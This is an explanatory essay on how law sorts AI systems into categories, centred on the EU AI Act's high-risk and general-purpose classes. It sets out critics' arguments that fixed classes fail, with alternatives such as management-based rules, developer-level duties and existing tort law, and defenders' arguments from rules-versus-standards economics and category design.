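# Legal categories for AI systems and the pigeonhole problem

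## What legal categories do and how sorting can fail

A legal category is a class of things, people or acts to which a law attaches consequences. Customs law sorts goods, medicines law sorts substances, and traffic law sorts vehicles. Legislators have begun to sort artificial intelligence in the same way. The European Union's AI Act, for example, attaches one set of duties to "high-risk" AI systems and another to "general-purpose" AI models. The pigeonhole problem is the trouble that follows when the things to be sorted do not fit the classes on offer. The name comes from the compartments of an old writing desk, where a clerk files each letter in one hole. (The pigeonhole principle in mathematics, by which some hole must hold two letters if there are more letters than holes, is something else.)

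A class in a law triggers a duty, through a rule of the form "whoever sells a thing of class C must do D". The duty applies only to things in C. Classes settle much of what the law requires in advance, and in the same way for everyone. Without them, legislators could order everyone to take reasonable care and leave the courts to work out, case by case, what that meant for a lift, a drug or a chatbot. A seller might then learn what the law required only after something had gone wrong, and an inspector would have to argue each case from scratch. But using classes makes a great deal depend on the sorting. If a harmless product is put in the wrong class, its seller bears compliance costs for no benefit, and if a dangerous product is left outside the class, it escapes the duties meant for it.

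### What a one-class scheme assumes

Classes C₁ to Cₙ over a set of things X are mutually exclusive if a thing can belong to only one of them at a time (Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j). They are exhaustive if together they cover everything in X (C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ = X). Each property can hold without the other. *Understanding Classification* points out that mutually exclusive categories on a computer form call for tabs or some other control that implies a single selection. A row of tick boxes lets the user choose several.

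A scheme with both properties gives each thing exactly one class at any moment. A one-class scheme in the strict sense also depends on two assumptions: that a thing's class stays the same over time, and that the lines between classes are sharp and match real differences between the things they separate.

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star gave the best-known account of this ideal in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classification in medicine and public administration. They describe a classification system as a set of literal or metaphorical boxes into which people put things in order to do some kind of work. An ideal system has three properties. It applies consistent principles, such as sorting letters by the date they arrived. Its categories are mutually exclusive, which for Bowker and Star includes being clearly bounded and permanent, so a rose does not become a daisy on some days.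 It is also complete, so a botanist who meets a new plant tries to name it rather than ignoring it.

Bowker and Star report that no working system they had looked at met these requirements, and they doubt that any could. People disagree about the sorting principle, ignore it, or mix several together. A library may follow the Library of Congress scheme and still keep its bestsellers on a rental shelf and its rare books in a locked room, which amounts to a second classification, by use, that is not in the catalogue. A family tree gives each child one mother and one father, but surrogacy or a DNA test can complicate the entry. In biological taxonomy, a new fossil find can force an expensive reordering of the whole system.

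Their finding covers only the systems they studied, so their doubt about all others is a judgement. Their view also allows a scheme to be imperfect but useful, as the library's is. The questions to ask about a law are therefore which assumption fails and whether the drafters have provided for that failure.

### Five faults and their repairs

Suppose a ferry company classes every vehicle as a motorcycle, a car or a goods vehicle. The clerk chooses the class at booking, and the class determines the fare.

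A builder arrives in a pick-up truck with a family in the cab and cement in the back. The truck is both a car and a goods vehicle. This fault, in which one thing fits two or more classes, is called overlap, and the company can repair it in two ways. It can charge the builder the car fare plus a freight supplement. The legal equivalent is cumulative duties, which give up mutual exclusivity and may repeat or contradict one another. Or the company can adopt a tie-break rule, such as "the higher fare applies", which keeps the classes mutually exclusive by picking one, but drops whatever the other class was meant to secure.

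Next, a woman arrives on a mobility scooter, which is none of the three. When a thing fits none of the listed classes, the scheme has a gap. The standard repair is a residual class, here a line at the foot of the tariff for "any other vehicle". This makes the scheme exhaustive, but only in form. The class may hold scooters, tractors and horse-drawn carts, so the company can hardly set one sensible fare for all of them. If the fare is zero, putting the scooter in the class has no consequence. The same is true of a law whose residual class carries no duties. The drafters may want that for harmless things, but it does nothing about a harmful thing they failed to foresee.

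Class change takes longer to show. A van travels out in March as a family car. Before its return trip in June, the owner fits racks and starts a delivery business, so a ticket that was correct when issued is now wrong. A reclassification trigger, an event that obliges someone to classify the thing again, deals with this if the event is easy to see and somebody has a reason to report it. A term such as "tell us if you change the vehicle's use" depends on the owner's honesty and works badly for gradual change, where no single day counts as the event.

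Cut-offs cause a different problem. If the company doubles the fare for cars longer than six metres, the fare for a car of 6.01 metres is twice the fare for one of 5.99, even though six metres marks no real difference between cars. Drivers just over the limit will take off their tow bars to avoid the higher fare. The company can fix this by grading the duty, here by charging per metre, so that a small difference in length makes a small difference in price. Yes-or-no duties, such as chaining a vehicle to the deck, can't be graded, so they still need a cut-off.

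The fifth fault is vague wording. Suppose the tariff defines a goods vehicle as one "in commercial use", and a cello teacher drives aboard on the way to a lesson with the instrument on the back seat. Two careful clerks may disagree about whether the car qualifies, and no further fact about it would settle the matter. The company can write a tighter definition, publish worked examples, or appoint someone whose ruling counts. Tightening the definition often replaces this fault with another. A rule of "more than 50 kilograms of goods", for example, is clear but introduces a cut-off.

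These five faults are a checklist rather than an established theory. If a law allows only one class per thing, and the things have many uses, overlap should cause disputes. If the law allows a thing to belong to several classes at once, there should be fewer disputes over which class applies and more complaints about duplicated duties. The list can't be used to predict how often a fault will occur or how much harm it will do. It also gives no reason to expect these faults to be worse for AI than for pick-up trucks, since that depends on the systems and the text of the laws.

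### The EU AI Act in outline

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. The Commission had proposed it in 2021 with classes for unacceptable, high and limited risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, the Council and the Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models. The finished law therefore sorts AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

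People and organisations have different duties depending on their role. *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online copy that includes the latest changes, defines these roles. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether free or paid. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use.

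The Act also separates models from systems. A general-purpose AI model displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The Parliament's researchers give OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. A general-purpose AI system is a usable product that is built on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. If a software firm builds a CV-sorting tool on a GPT model and sells it to a bank, OpenAI is the provider of the model, the firm is the provider of the system, and the bank is the deployer.

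The Commission describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The top level consists of nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems come next, followed by systems with transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content. The last level is a residual class of systems with minimal or no risk, which the Act leaves unregulated. The Commission presents these levels as a pyramid, which suggests that each system belongs to only one, though the legal text may work differently.

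The European Commission's *Article 6*, the Act's main classification rule, sets out two routes to high-risk status. The product route requires a system to meet two conditions. First, the system must be a product covered by one of the EU product-safety laws in Annex I, or its provider must intend it as a safety component of such a product. Second, that law must require a third-party assessment of the product before sale. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

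The other route is a list of uses in Annex III, which includes scoring exams, sorting job applications, judging creditworthiness and identifying people remotely by their biometric data. A provider can escape this route if its system poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work a human has already completed;
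- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The escape closes if the system profiles people. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system.

High-risk status brings duties of risk management, data quality, technical documentation, cybersecurity, quality management and monitoring after sale. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a guide for companies, gives two questions to answer before classifying a product: whether it is an AI system, and what its intended purpose is. "Intended purpose" means the use the provider intends for the system, as shown in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Classification therefore depends heavily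 on what the provider writes. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

General-purpose models have their own chapter, and its duties apply regardless of how a model is used. According to a summary of the annexes by EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace-safety agency, model providers must draw up technical documentation and supply information to the companies that build on their models. Training compute is one of the tests for a further class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

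The EU amended this scheme before most of it had taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It mainly delayed the scheme because technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. The amendment also clarified the definition of "safety component", which legislators had found too unclear for providers to apply and liable to cover systems that did not warrant inclusion. Under the new text, AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that saves electricity in a lift is therefore excluded if a malfunction would only waste power, but not if it could make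 the lift fall.

The legislators made other changes that affect sorting. They moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, and told the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law. They added a rule that settles which assessment procedure applies to systems that qualify by both routes. They also added a residual code for emerging technologies to the list that defines which AI systems an assessment body may examine. The ninth prohibition, also new, covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks this ban if the system is intended to generate such material, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system and the safeguards against it are inadequate.

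The current main dates below come from the amended Act and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The deadline for older models comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, apart from the high-risk duties |
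| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for systems under Annex I |

The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) reports the start of the ninth prohibition, which is only days old in early December 2026. The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to any provider, so there is no enforcement record to show how well the high-risk class works. Claims about it rest on the Act's wording, official guidance and experience with older laws. Many systems will remain outside the duties even after they begin to apply, because a high-risk system already on the market by then is covered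 only if its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

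## The view that fixed categories fail for AI

Before the European Union had finished the AI Act, critics began to argue that its classes did not suit the systems then coming onto the market. A class has to be defined by something fixed, such as a use or a known risk. On this view, a general-purpose system has neither when its provider releases it, so drawing the classes more carefully would not help.

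### Systems without an intended purpose

Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the difficulty to EU product-safety law, from which the Act's drafters took the idea of intended purpose. Their example is geotextiles, permeable synthetic fabrics that builders use to drain or reinforce ground. A manufacturer follows one technical standard for fabric meant for roads and another for fabric meant for dams. This works because the uses are few and the manufacturer knows them in advance.

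Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose also shapes what the high-risk duties require. The provider has to test the system against measures that suit its purpose, make it accurate enough for that purpose, and use data appropriate to the people it will affect. A firm that sells a CV-sorting tool can do all of this. For example, it can check whether the tool marks down applicants from protected groups.

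OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, in June 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed the Act. GPT-3 had no intended purpose in this sense. Its successor, GPT-4, could play chess, though badly, and OpenAI hadn't set out to teach it. Boine and Rolnick argue that the provider of such a system can't meet the high-risk duties because it doesn't know whether customers will use the system for anything on the high-risk list. They say it can't comply as a precaution either, because the right data and level of accuracy differ between uses, and there are too many uses to prepare for.

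The problem then passes to whoever puts the system to a high-risk use, often a school, a court or an emergency service. Boine and Rolnick foresaw three possible outcomes: these bodies might ignore the law, avoid general-purpose systems for such work, or try to comply. Complying would mean getting access to the training data, writing the technical documentation and usually retraining the model, which few local authorities could afford.

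This argument is weaker for a product built for one job. The maker of the CV-sorting tool can test it for that purpose, whatever model it uses, although the maker still needs information from the model's provider. The argument is strongest for a general-purpose chat assistant, which a teacher can ask to grade exams.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, took two opposite approaches to general-purpose systems while revising the proposal. Its November 2021 draft treated them as having no intended purpose, so selling one triggered no duties. The May 2022 draft imposed most of the high-risk duties on any such system that might have a high-risk use, unless the provider had excluded those uses in its instructions. Boine and Rolnick expected providers would have written the exclusion into their terms. The Council's final version left the details to a later act.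 The treatment of general-purpose tools is still in dispute, now over paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems.

Boine and Rolnick also reject the premise that a system is dangerous only in a sensitive setting. Lawyers have filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot had invented, and ChatGPT produced a false story about a radio host embezzling money. Researchers changed a drug-discovery model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, and obtained 40,000 possible chemical weapons. An official who had sorted each of these systems correctly by intended use could still have missed the danger. The examples show that a list of uses leaves out some harms, but not that it works badly for the uses it covers. Other laws, such as libel law, may deal with some of the harms it omits.

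Their paper assessed the European Parliament's text of June 2023. The final Act partly addresses their criticism by setting separate duties for general-purpose models. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, describes these duties as a parallel regime added to a framework built around context. A defender of the Act, writing in Tech Policy Press, concedes that the original design had a gap here. But the chapter that added these duties did not change how the high-risk list works. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) examined the final text and still found general-purpose AI hard to place in any of the four risk levels because it has no specific purpose.

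### Many uses and a closed list

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, give a more general account of why AI is hard to sort. They describe three kinds of variety, or heterogeneity:

- Design heterogeneity is variety in how developers build and train AI tools.
- Use heterogeneity is variety in what people do with them. It arises because developers make many tools for one job each, and also because they make single tools that can do many jobs.
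- Problem heterogeneity is the range of risks that follows. A tool that misreads cancer scans causes different trouble from one that makes a car brake too late.

Some critics of fixed categories compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife, which people can use in more ways than anyone could list in advance. In one of their examples, a restaurant uses such a model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen. The restaurant then lets the same model, possibly with no change to the software, answer customers' questions about allergens, where a wrong answer could kill someone. The user matters too, because an experienced lawyer will probably notice that a chatbot has invented a case, while a prisoner without a lawyer probably won't.

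On this account, risk depends on the system, its use and the circumstances. If a regulator classifies the system alone, the class can track the risk only when the risk stays roughly constant across the uses and circumstances the system will meet. That may be nearly true of a program that classifies tumours, but it is false of a chatbot. A list of uses such as Annex III takes account of the use, provided that somebody knows what it will be, but still mostly ignores the circumstances.

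Coglianese and Crum criticize prescriptive rules, which specify how firms must design, train or use a product. They do not reject classes as such, and they accept that the level of scrutiny should vary with a system's capabilities and surroundings, just as some rules on knives depend on blade length or apply only on aircraft.

A more direct criticism of the AI Act's classes is that legislators fixed them in advance. Under Annex III, a provider checks its system against a closed list of uses instead of starting from the risk the system poses. The list can therefore cover harmless tools, such as software that finds duplicate records or improves the wording of a text, because of the sector in which people use them. The provider can claim an exemption but has to justify it. The classes can also miss dangerous systems, such as health care software that the law does not count as a medical device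 but whose mistakes could hurt patients. Only providers of systems already in the high-risk class must run a risk-management system, so other providers have no such duty to find out whether their systems are dangerous.

The evidence behind the list is also thin. When the Commission proposed the Act, it acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultations. The Act contains criteria for adding new uses, but the EU has not explained how the drafters applied them to the original uses. Classifying models instead of uses also creates uncertainty. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act has turned "systemic risk", the test for the most heavily regulated general-purpose models, into a flexible but uncertain legal category.

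However, the Commission can add, change or remove uses in Annex III without a new law. A fair version of the objection is therefore that officials will amend the list too slowly and on too little evidence.

### Four predictions

The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so much of the critics' case is about what they expect to go wrong. Those expectations can be turned into predictions and checked against other parts of AI law and older laws that also sort things into classes.

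| Prediction | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with many uses will bear duties they don't need or escape duties they do | Similar systems land in different classes because their providers describe them differently | Similar systems get the same treatment, and the duties follow the actual use |
| Updated systems will keep outdated labels | A system's abilities or uses change and nobody classifies it again | Reclassification triggers work before the change does harm |
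| New kinds of system will go unregulated until someone amends the list | A long wait between first sale and amendment, with harm in between | Broad wording, a residual class or a quick amendment covers the newcomer |
| Firms will design around the lines | Products cluster just outside a class without being any safer | Firms ignore the lines, or stay outside a class by making products safer |

The prediction about many-use systems needs the most care, because a critic could describe almost any outcome as too much or too little regulation, making the prediction impossible to refute. Duties that vary with the provider's wording are better evidence that fixed categories fail, since two equally risky systems should not have different duties merely because one company wrote longer terms of use.

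The Act's history gives some support to the prediction about new kinds of system. About five years passed between the release of GPT-3 and the start of the duties for providers of general-purpose models. But those years include the time the EU took to write the whole law, so they are weak evidence of how quickly officials could amend an existing list. Other laws, including data-protection law, applied in the meantime.

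Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that developers may have an incentive to keep their models just below a regulatory cut-off in computing power. They expect the details of how to count that power to give companies room to do so.

Finding these faults in some cases would not prove the critics right, since customs officers and pharmacists face hard cases too. To show that fixed classes fail for AI, the critics must show that the usual repairs don't work or that they cause more trouble than doing without the classes. The second comparison depends on what the critics would do instead.

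### Risk management and case-by-case assessment

Coglianese and Crum favour what they call management-based regulation. A developer must write a plan for identifying and monitoring its system's risks. It then sets up procedures to control them, including audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), and records the changes it makes as it learns more. Government inspectors or outside auditors check both the plan and how well the developer follows it. The regulator doesn't need to foresee the allergen question, because the developer has a duty to look for such uses.

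The AI Act already requires something similar from providers of high-risk systems. The proposal would extend the duty to firms outside that class, and legislators would still have to decide which ones. A very broad duty can burden even routine uses of AI. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk-management plans and impact assessments from many businesses whose AI systems affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the post. Exempting trivial uses would avoid this, but legislators would then have to sort uses into categories again. Coglianese and Crum's own preference for varying the scrutiny also implies some sorting.

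The approach also depends on firms looking hard for problems. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms need the right incentives, and that their efforts may slacken when regulators stop paying attention. Boine and Rolnick warn that AI companies disagree about how risky similar systems are, and that under self-assessment a company that reports high risks may have to wait longer to sell its product than a rival that reports low ones. The law would then favour the company that had looked less carefully. Outside audits could reduce this advantage if the auditors had enough access and expertise. Coglianese and Crum cite earlier research to say that management-based rules have worked in other industries with varied risks, but they give no results showing how well the rules might work for AI.

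A different remedy is to weigh the risks and benefits of each system individually. EU law on medical devices allows a manufacturer to treat a risk as acceptable if the benefits outweigh it. A hospital might therefore be allowed to use an opaque neural network that diagnoses a disease much more accurately than a simpler program whose reasoning doctors can follow. The AI Act contains no such general test. When the Commission adds a use to Annex III, it must consider the likely benefits, but only as one factor among several.

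However, medical device law does this weighing within a set of classes. It first sorts devices by risk, and a device's class helps determine how closely an outside body examines it. The example therefore supports adding a risk-benefit test to classes more than it supports abolishing them. If officials judged every system from scratch, they would have to decide a very large number of cases, and providers would lose the advance notice that classes give. The shortage of evidence that weakens Annex III would weaken these decisions too. Some interests are also hard to weigh against each other, such as faster hiring for most applicants and unlawful discrimination against a few.

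In a milder version, the Commission keeps the list but revises it with better evidence and weighs benefits separately. That would meet some of the objections to Annex III, but it would repair the classes rather than replace them.

### Rules for large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, propose attaching duties to the companies that build frontier AI, the most advanced systems. They expected only five to ten US firms to be able to build these systems, and they compare those firms to banks. A financial product can become risky overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, so US law places many duties on the bank itself. It makes sense to regulate drugs one at a time, by contrast, because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

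They argue, for several reasons, that a single model is the wrong thing to regulate. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In the same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with less compute than that. Developers also make new systems by adjusting and combining old ones, so it is often unclear what counts as a new model. Some dangers also don't come from any one model. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm from a careless company, or two models that are fairly safe alone might be dangerous together.

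Under their scheme, a large developer could have to report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it finds in the systems it is training, storing or running. Nobody would have to decide whether an update had produced a new model. This handles class change well because the duty stays with the company while its products change.

The law would still have to define which companies it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, so a company spending $990 million falls outside it. They reply that companies' budgets change more slowly than models do and are easier for legislators to follow, which seems right. But the sample text counts only spending on AI meant to perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks" with adaptability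 or reasoning at least comparable to a typical human's. Someone would have to interpret those words before adding up the spending, so the definition of a covered company still depends on the general-purpose class, whose boundaries are vague.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two other objections themselves. The first is that a developer might split its research among several companies to keep each below the limit. They think courts could deal with this by treating companies under common control as one, as banking regulators do, and that the split would be obvious in so small an industry. The second objection, which they find harder to answer, is that dangerous abilities will spread to developers well behind the frontier. The law might then need to impose some duties on those developers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to how it should do so.

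They also leave out narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims or recognises faces, so their proposal could replace part of the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, but not Annex III. They discuss mixed schemes too, in which a company qualifies through both its spending and the computing power used for one of its models. California's SB 53 similarly combines a computing threshold with a financial one.

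### Leaving AI to existing law

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators should rarely write special rules for a new technology. Courts can apply the general law of negligence, contract and fraud to AI, as they did to earlier inventions. When lifts were new, US judges held lift owners to the ordinary duty of reasonable care. State legislatures then added detailed rules about ropes, brakes and operators. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities with more than 50,000 people. Such rules become outdated as machines change and are hard to repeal.

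Dickinson's best example is defamation. Libel law has never required a human author, so it can cover a chatbot's false accusation, even though that may look like a new kind of wrong. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia case in which a telephone company faced liability because its directory had printed a garage's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". Liability depends on whether a company published the statement and was at fault, for example by leaving it in place after learning that it was false. A court can decide that without first classifying the chatbot.

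Accidents without a clear fault are harder. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle, investigators may be unable to tell whether the code, the training data or the interaction of several parts was to blame. Dickinson concedes that ordinary negligence law works poorly here, but lists several ways courts could respond. They could award nothing and leave the loss to insurance, make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault, or presume that the manufacturer was careless and let it try to show otherwise. Courts have long made that presumption in cases such as a pedestrian being hit by a barrel falling from a warehouse. Dickinson does not choose between these options, so a manufacturer would not know in advance which one a court would adopt.

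Courts also act only after someone has been harmed. The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to take care beforehand, but Coglianese and Crum point out that uncertainty about the outcome can weaken that incentive. The victim may struggle to show whether the developer, the data supplier, the firm that adapted the model or the user caused the harm. Some victims won't sue because they don't know they were harmed; a job applicant, for example, may never learn that a program ranked her last.

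Courts use categories too. US product liability law separates defects in manufacturing, design and warnings, and makes it easiest to recover for manufacturing defects. A judge dealing with the self-driving car may have to decide which kind of defect, if any, the car had. Courts have an advantage over a closed list because they can adjust these categories as cases arrive, without waiting for a legislature. But much of the existing law that Dickinson relies on is legislation. The Federal Trade Commission Act, for example, prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices of any kind, including misleading website designs that its drafters could not have imagined in 1914. A legislature can therefore act before a technology exists if it bans a kind of conduct instead of trying to list products.

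## The view that categories can be made to work

Defenders of legal classes can admit that some things will always fit them badly. Courts, auditors and officials who judge each system separately also make mistakes, and their work costs money. Defenders argue that a class can be worth having despite its errors, that good design limits those errors, and that critics misunderstand what legal classes are for.

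### When a class is worth its errors

Lawyers often illustrate the first point with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) supposes that the rule is meant to reduce noise. The ban does nothing about a noisy protest march, yet it keeps out an imaginary car that makes no sound and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. A ban on "noise that disturbs other visitors" would match the goal better, but people would then have to work out what counts as disturbing. Bennett Moses considers it virtually impossible to write a rule that is perfectly clear and also covers exactly the right cases. If so, a few misfits in an AI law don't show that it is worse than other laws.

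A rule is worth having if its errors do less harm than the uncertainty of doing without it. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, made this comparison in economic terms. In his account, a rule settles in advance what people must do, while a standard leaves much of that to whoever judges their conduct afterwards. A rule might list the chemicals that factories may not release into the water supply. A standard would forbid the release of "hazardous" chemicals and let a court decide, after a spill, whether the chemical was hazardous. The rule costs more to write, because someone has to study the chemicals first, but less to apply, because factories and courts need only check the list. The legislature pays for the drafting once, and factories and courts save money each time they apply the rule.

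Whether a defined class or a general standard is cheaper depends on how many tools the law must deal with. In an invented example, a legislature can spend €2 million working out which hiring tools are dangerous and defining a class for them, or €0.2 million on a standard that requires every developer to take reasonable care. Under the class, each developer spends €1,000 checking whether the law covers its tool, and errors in the class cause losses averaging €4,000 per tool. Under the standard, each developer spends €10,000 on advice and studies, but losses from errors average only €1,000 per tool.

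| Number of tools | Total cost with a class | Total cost with a standard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | €2.5 million | €1.3 million |
| 300 | €3.5 million | €3.5 million |
| 1,000 | €7.0 million | €11.2 million |

The class saves €6,000 per tool, so it recovers its extra €1.8 million in drafting costs at 300 tools.

The example is generous to the standard, because it assumes that a standard leads to fewer errors. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) argues that standards often lead to more. When people can't easily find out what the law requires, some give up harmless activities and others go ahead with harmful ones, thinking a penalty unlikely. A court may draw fine distinctions later, but these affect behaviour only if people anticipated them. Standards are also not always subtler than rules. A dispute over a modest sum doesn't justify extensive expert studies, and tax codes make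 far more distinctions than a jury would if asked to set a fair tax bill.

Whether a rule is worth writing in advance depends on how often people do what it covers, which may be much more often than the number of court cases suggests. Many small dry cleaners use the same fluids, and few could work out the effects of dumping them, so it makes sense for lawmakers to specify in advance how to dispose of them. For a chemical that hardly anyone uses, studying those effects may not be worth the money. By the same reasoning, a legal category suits a common product such as a CV-sorting tool better than a system built once for a single customer.

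Uncertainty causes other problems too. Under the law of negligence, slightly more care can free a company from a large liability, so a company that is unsure how much care the law requires may take too much. Kaplow gives the example of doctors who practise defensive medicine, but notes that very great uncertainty can also lead to too little care. If an official has to approve a product before sale, the developer gets a definite answer in time, though officials may have to answer the same question for one product after another.

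Another argument for certainty doesn't depend on cost. Dagan, in *Doctrinal Categories, Legal Realism, and the Rule of Law* (2015), points out that the rule of law requires law to guide the people subject to it and to constrain officials' power. Deciding every case afresh threatens both, because people can't plan and no public rule stops officials from deciding by personal preference.

The cost argument weakens when technology changes faster than legislators can amend the rules. Suppose the 1,000 hiring tools arrive over five years, at 200 a year, and the legislature has to repeat its whole study every year. Drafting then costs €10 million, which brings the total to €15 million, compared with €11.2 million for the standard. Leaving the old class in place may be no better. If it becomes so outdated that errors cost €10,000 per tool, it saves nothing on any tool and so never recovers its drafting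 costs.

Kaplow replies that the prospect of change reduces the benefit of a rule without removing it. Legislators often revise tax codes, and taxpayers still get useful guidance between revisions. Change also makes standards harder to predict. In the example, if each of the four later revisions costs only €0.5 million, the class costs €9 million in total and is still the cheaper choice. The two sides therefore disagree about how quickly and cheaply officials can revise a class. The AI Act offers some evidence for each side. The Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses without a new law, but clarifying the term "safety component" took an amending regulation.

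### Designing classes that are hard to game

Kaplow concedes that detailed rules can make evasion easier, most obviously in tax, because people can see exactly where the line is. Fennell's *Sizing Up Categories* (2021) examines how lawmakers might design classes to reduce such evasion. They can make the classes finer, which Fennell calls splitting, or broader, which she calls lumping.

The most extreme form of splitting replaces classes with a sliding scale, like the ferry fare charged by the metre, so there is no threshold that people would gain by avoiding. But a scale needs a quantity to measure, and if several things matter and people disagree about how to weigh them, nobody can combine them into one number. Some differences, such as the difference between a tiger and an elephant, aren't matters of degree. A compromise is to keep the class and vary its consequences, as criminal courts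 do when they find defendants either guilty or not guilty but give the guilty sentences of different lengths.

The case for lumping is less obvious, and Fennell explains it with health insurance. Suppose an insurer covers only kidney disease and has to charge everyone the same price. The policy will attract people who know they are at high risk, so the price will rise and low-risk customers will leave. If the policy also covers breast cancer, someone at low risk of one disease may stay because they are at high risk of the other. The broader policy is more stable as long as the two risks don't rise and fall together. A policy that covers more years can also help, because people know less about their health in the distant future.

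The same idea can apply to a legal class. Some American air passengers passed off their pets as assistance animals to avoid paying fees. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation responded by narrowing the class to dogs trained to help a person with a disability, and it let airlines require paperwork. Online commentators had suggested a different rule, under which anyone who flies with an assistance animal once must bring it on every later flight. That would discourage a pet owner who also travels for work from making a false claim. Fennell acknowledges that the rule wouldn't deter someone who flies only on family holidays, and that it would be unfair to passengers who need an animal on some trips but not on others.

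A class can also be harder to manipulate if lawmakers use it for several purposes. A conservation group that sued to protect the red wolf said only 14 were known to survive in the wild, but scientists have debated whether the red wolf is a separate species. A narrow definition of the species helps the group, because losing those animals would then be an extinction. But breeders who want more genetic diversity benefit from a broad definition, which gives them more animals to choose from. Anyone who needs both legal protection and a breeding programme has less reason to push the definition to either extreme.

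The equivalent for AI would be to hold developers to their own descriptions of their products. A company that avoids high-risk duties by declaring that its chat assistant is not for hiring would then have to turn away employers who want to use it for hiring. If employers can ignore the declaration and use the assistant for hiring anyway, the company loses no business by making the declaration and still has an incentive to make it.

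Fennell also considers how lawmakers move a line once they have drawn it. In a puzzle she takes from Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff, ten ranked associates at a law firm vote on the standard for becoming a partner. They begin by agreeing to promote everyone. The top nine then vote to exclude the weakest, which raises the average quality of the partners. Next the top eight vote to exclude the ninth, with support from the tenth, who would like a stronger colleague among the rejected. This continues until nobody is promoted, which none of them wanted. Allowing the line to move only in large steps could have prevented this. For a list like Annex III, that would mean making amendments in batches, but new dangers would then stay off the list for longer.

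Lumping has its own drawbacks because it treats different things as equivalent. If a conservation scheme counts all habitat as the same, a builder may be able to develop the middle of a forest in return for preserving land at its edge, even though breaking up the forest does more ecological damage. Fennell says it would be "an amazing coincidence" if opposing incentives usually balanced at the right point. Lawmakers can consider lumping, but a given AI class may not have incentives that offset each other.

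### Broad classes and new technology

Lawmakers can also define classes so broadly that most inventions fall inside them. *Detecting Disruption* (Brownsword and DiMatteo, 2025) argues that technological innovation will not force lawmakers to redraw classes that are broad enough. For example, a car with electric windows is still a vehicle under traffic rules that predate such windows. US copyright law restricts copying "by any method now known or later developed", so a new kind of copier did not by itself require an amendment. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made fun of a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a dispute over a butter churn because no law mentioned churns.

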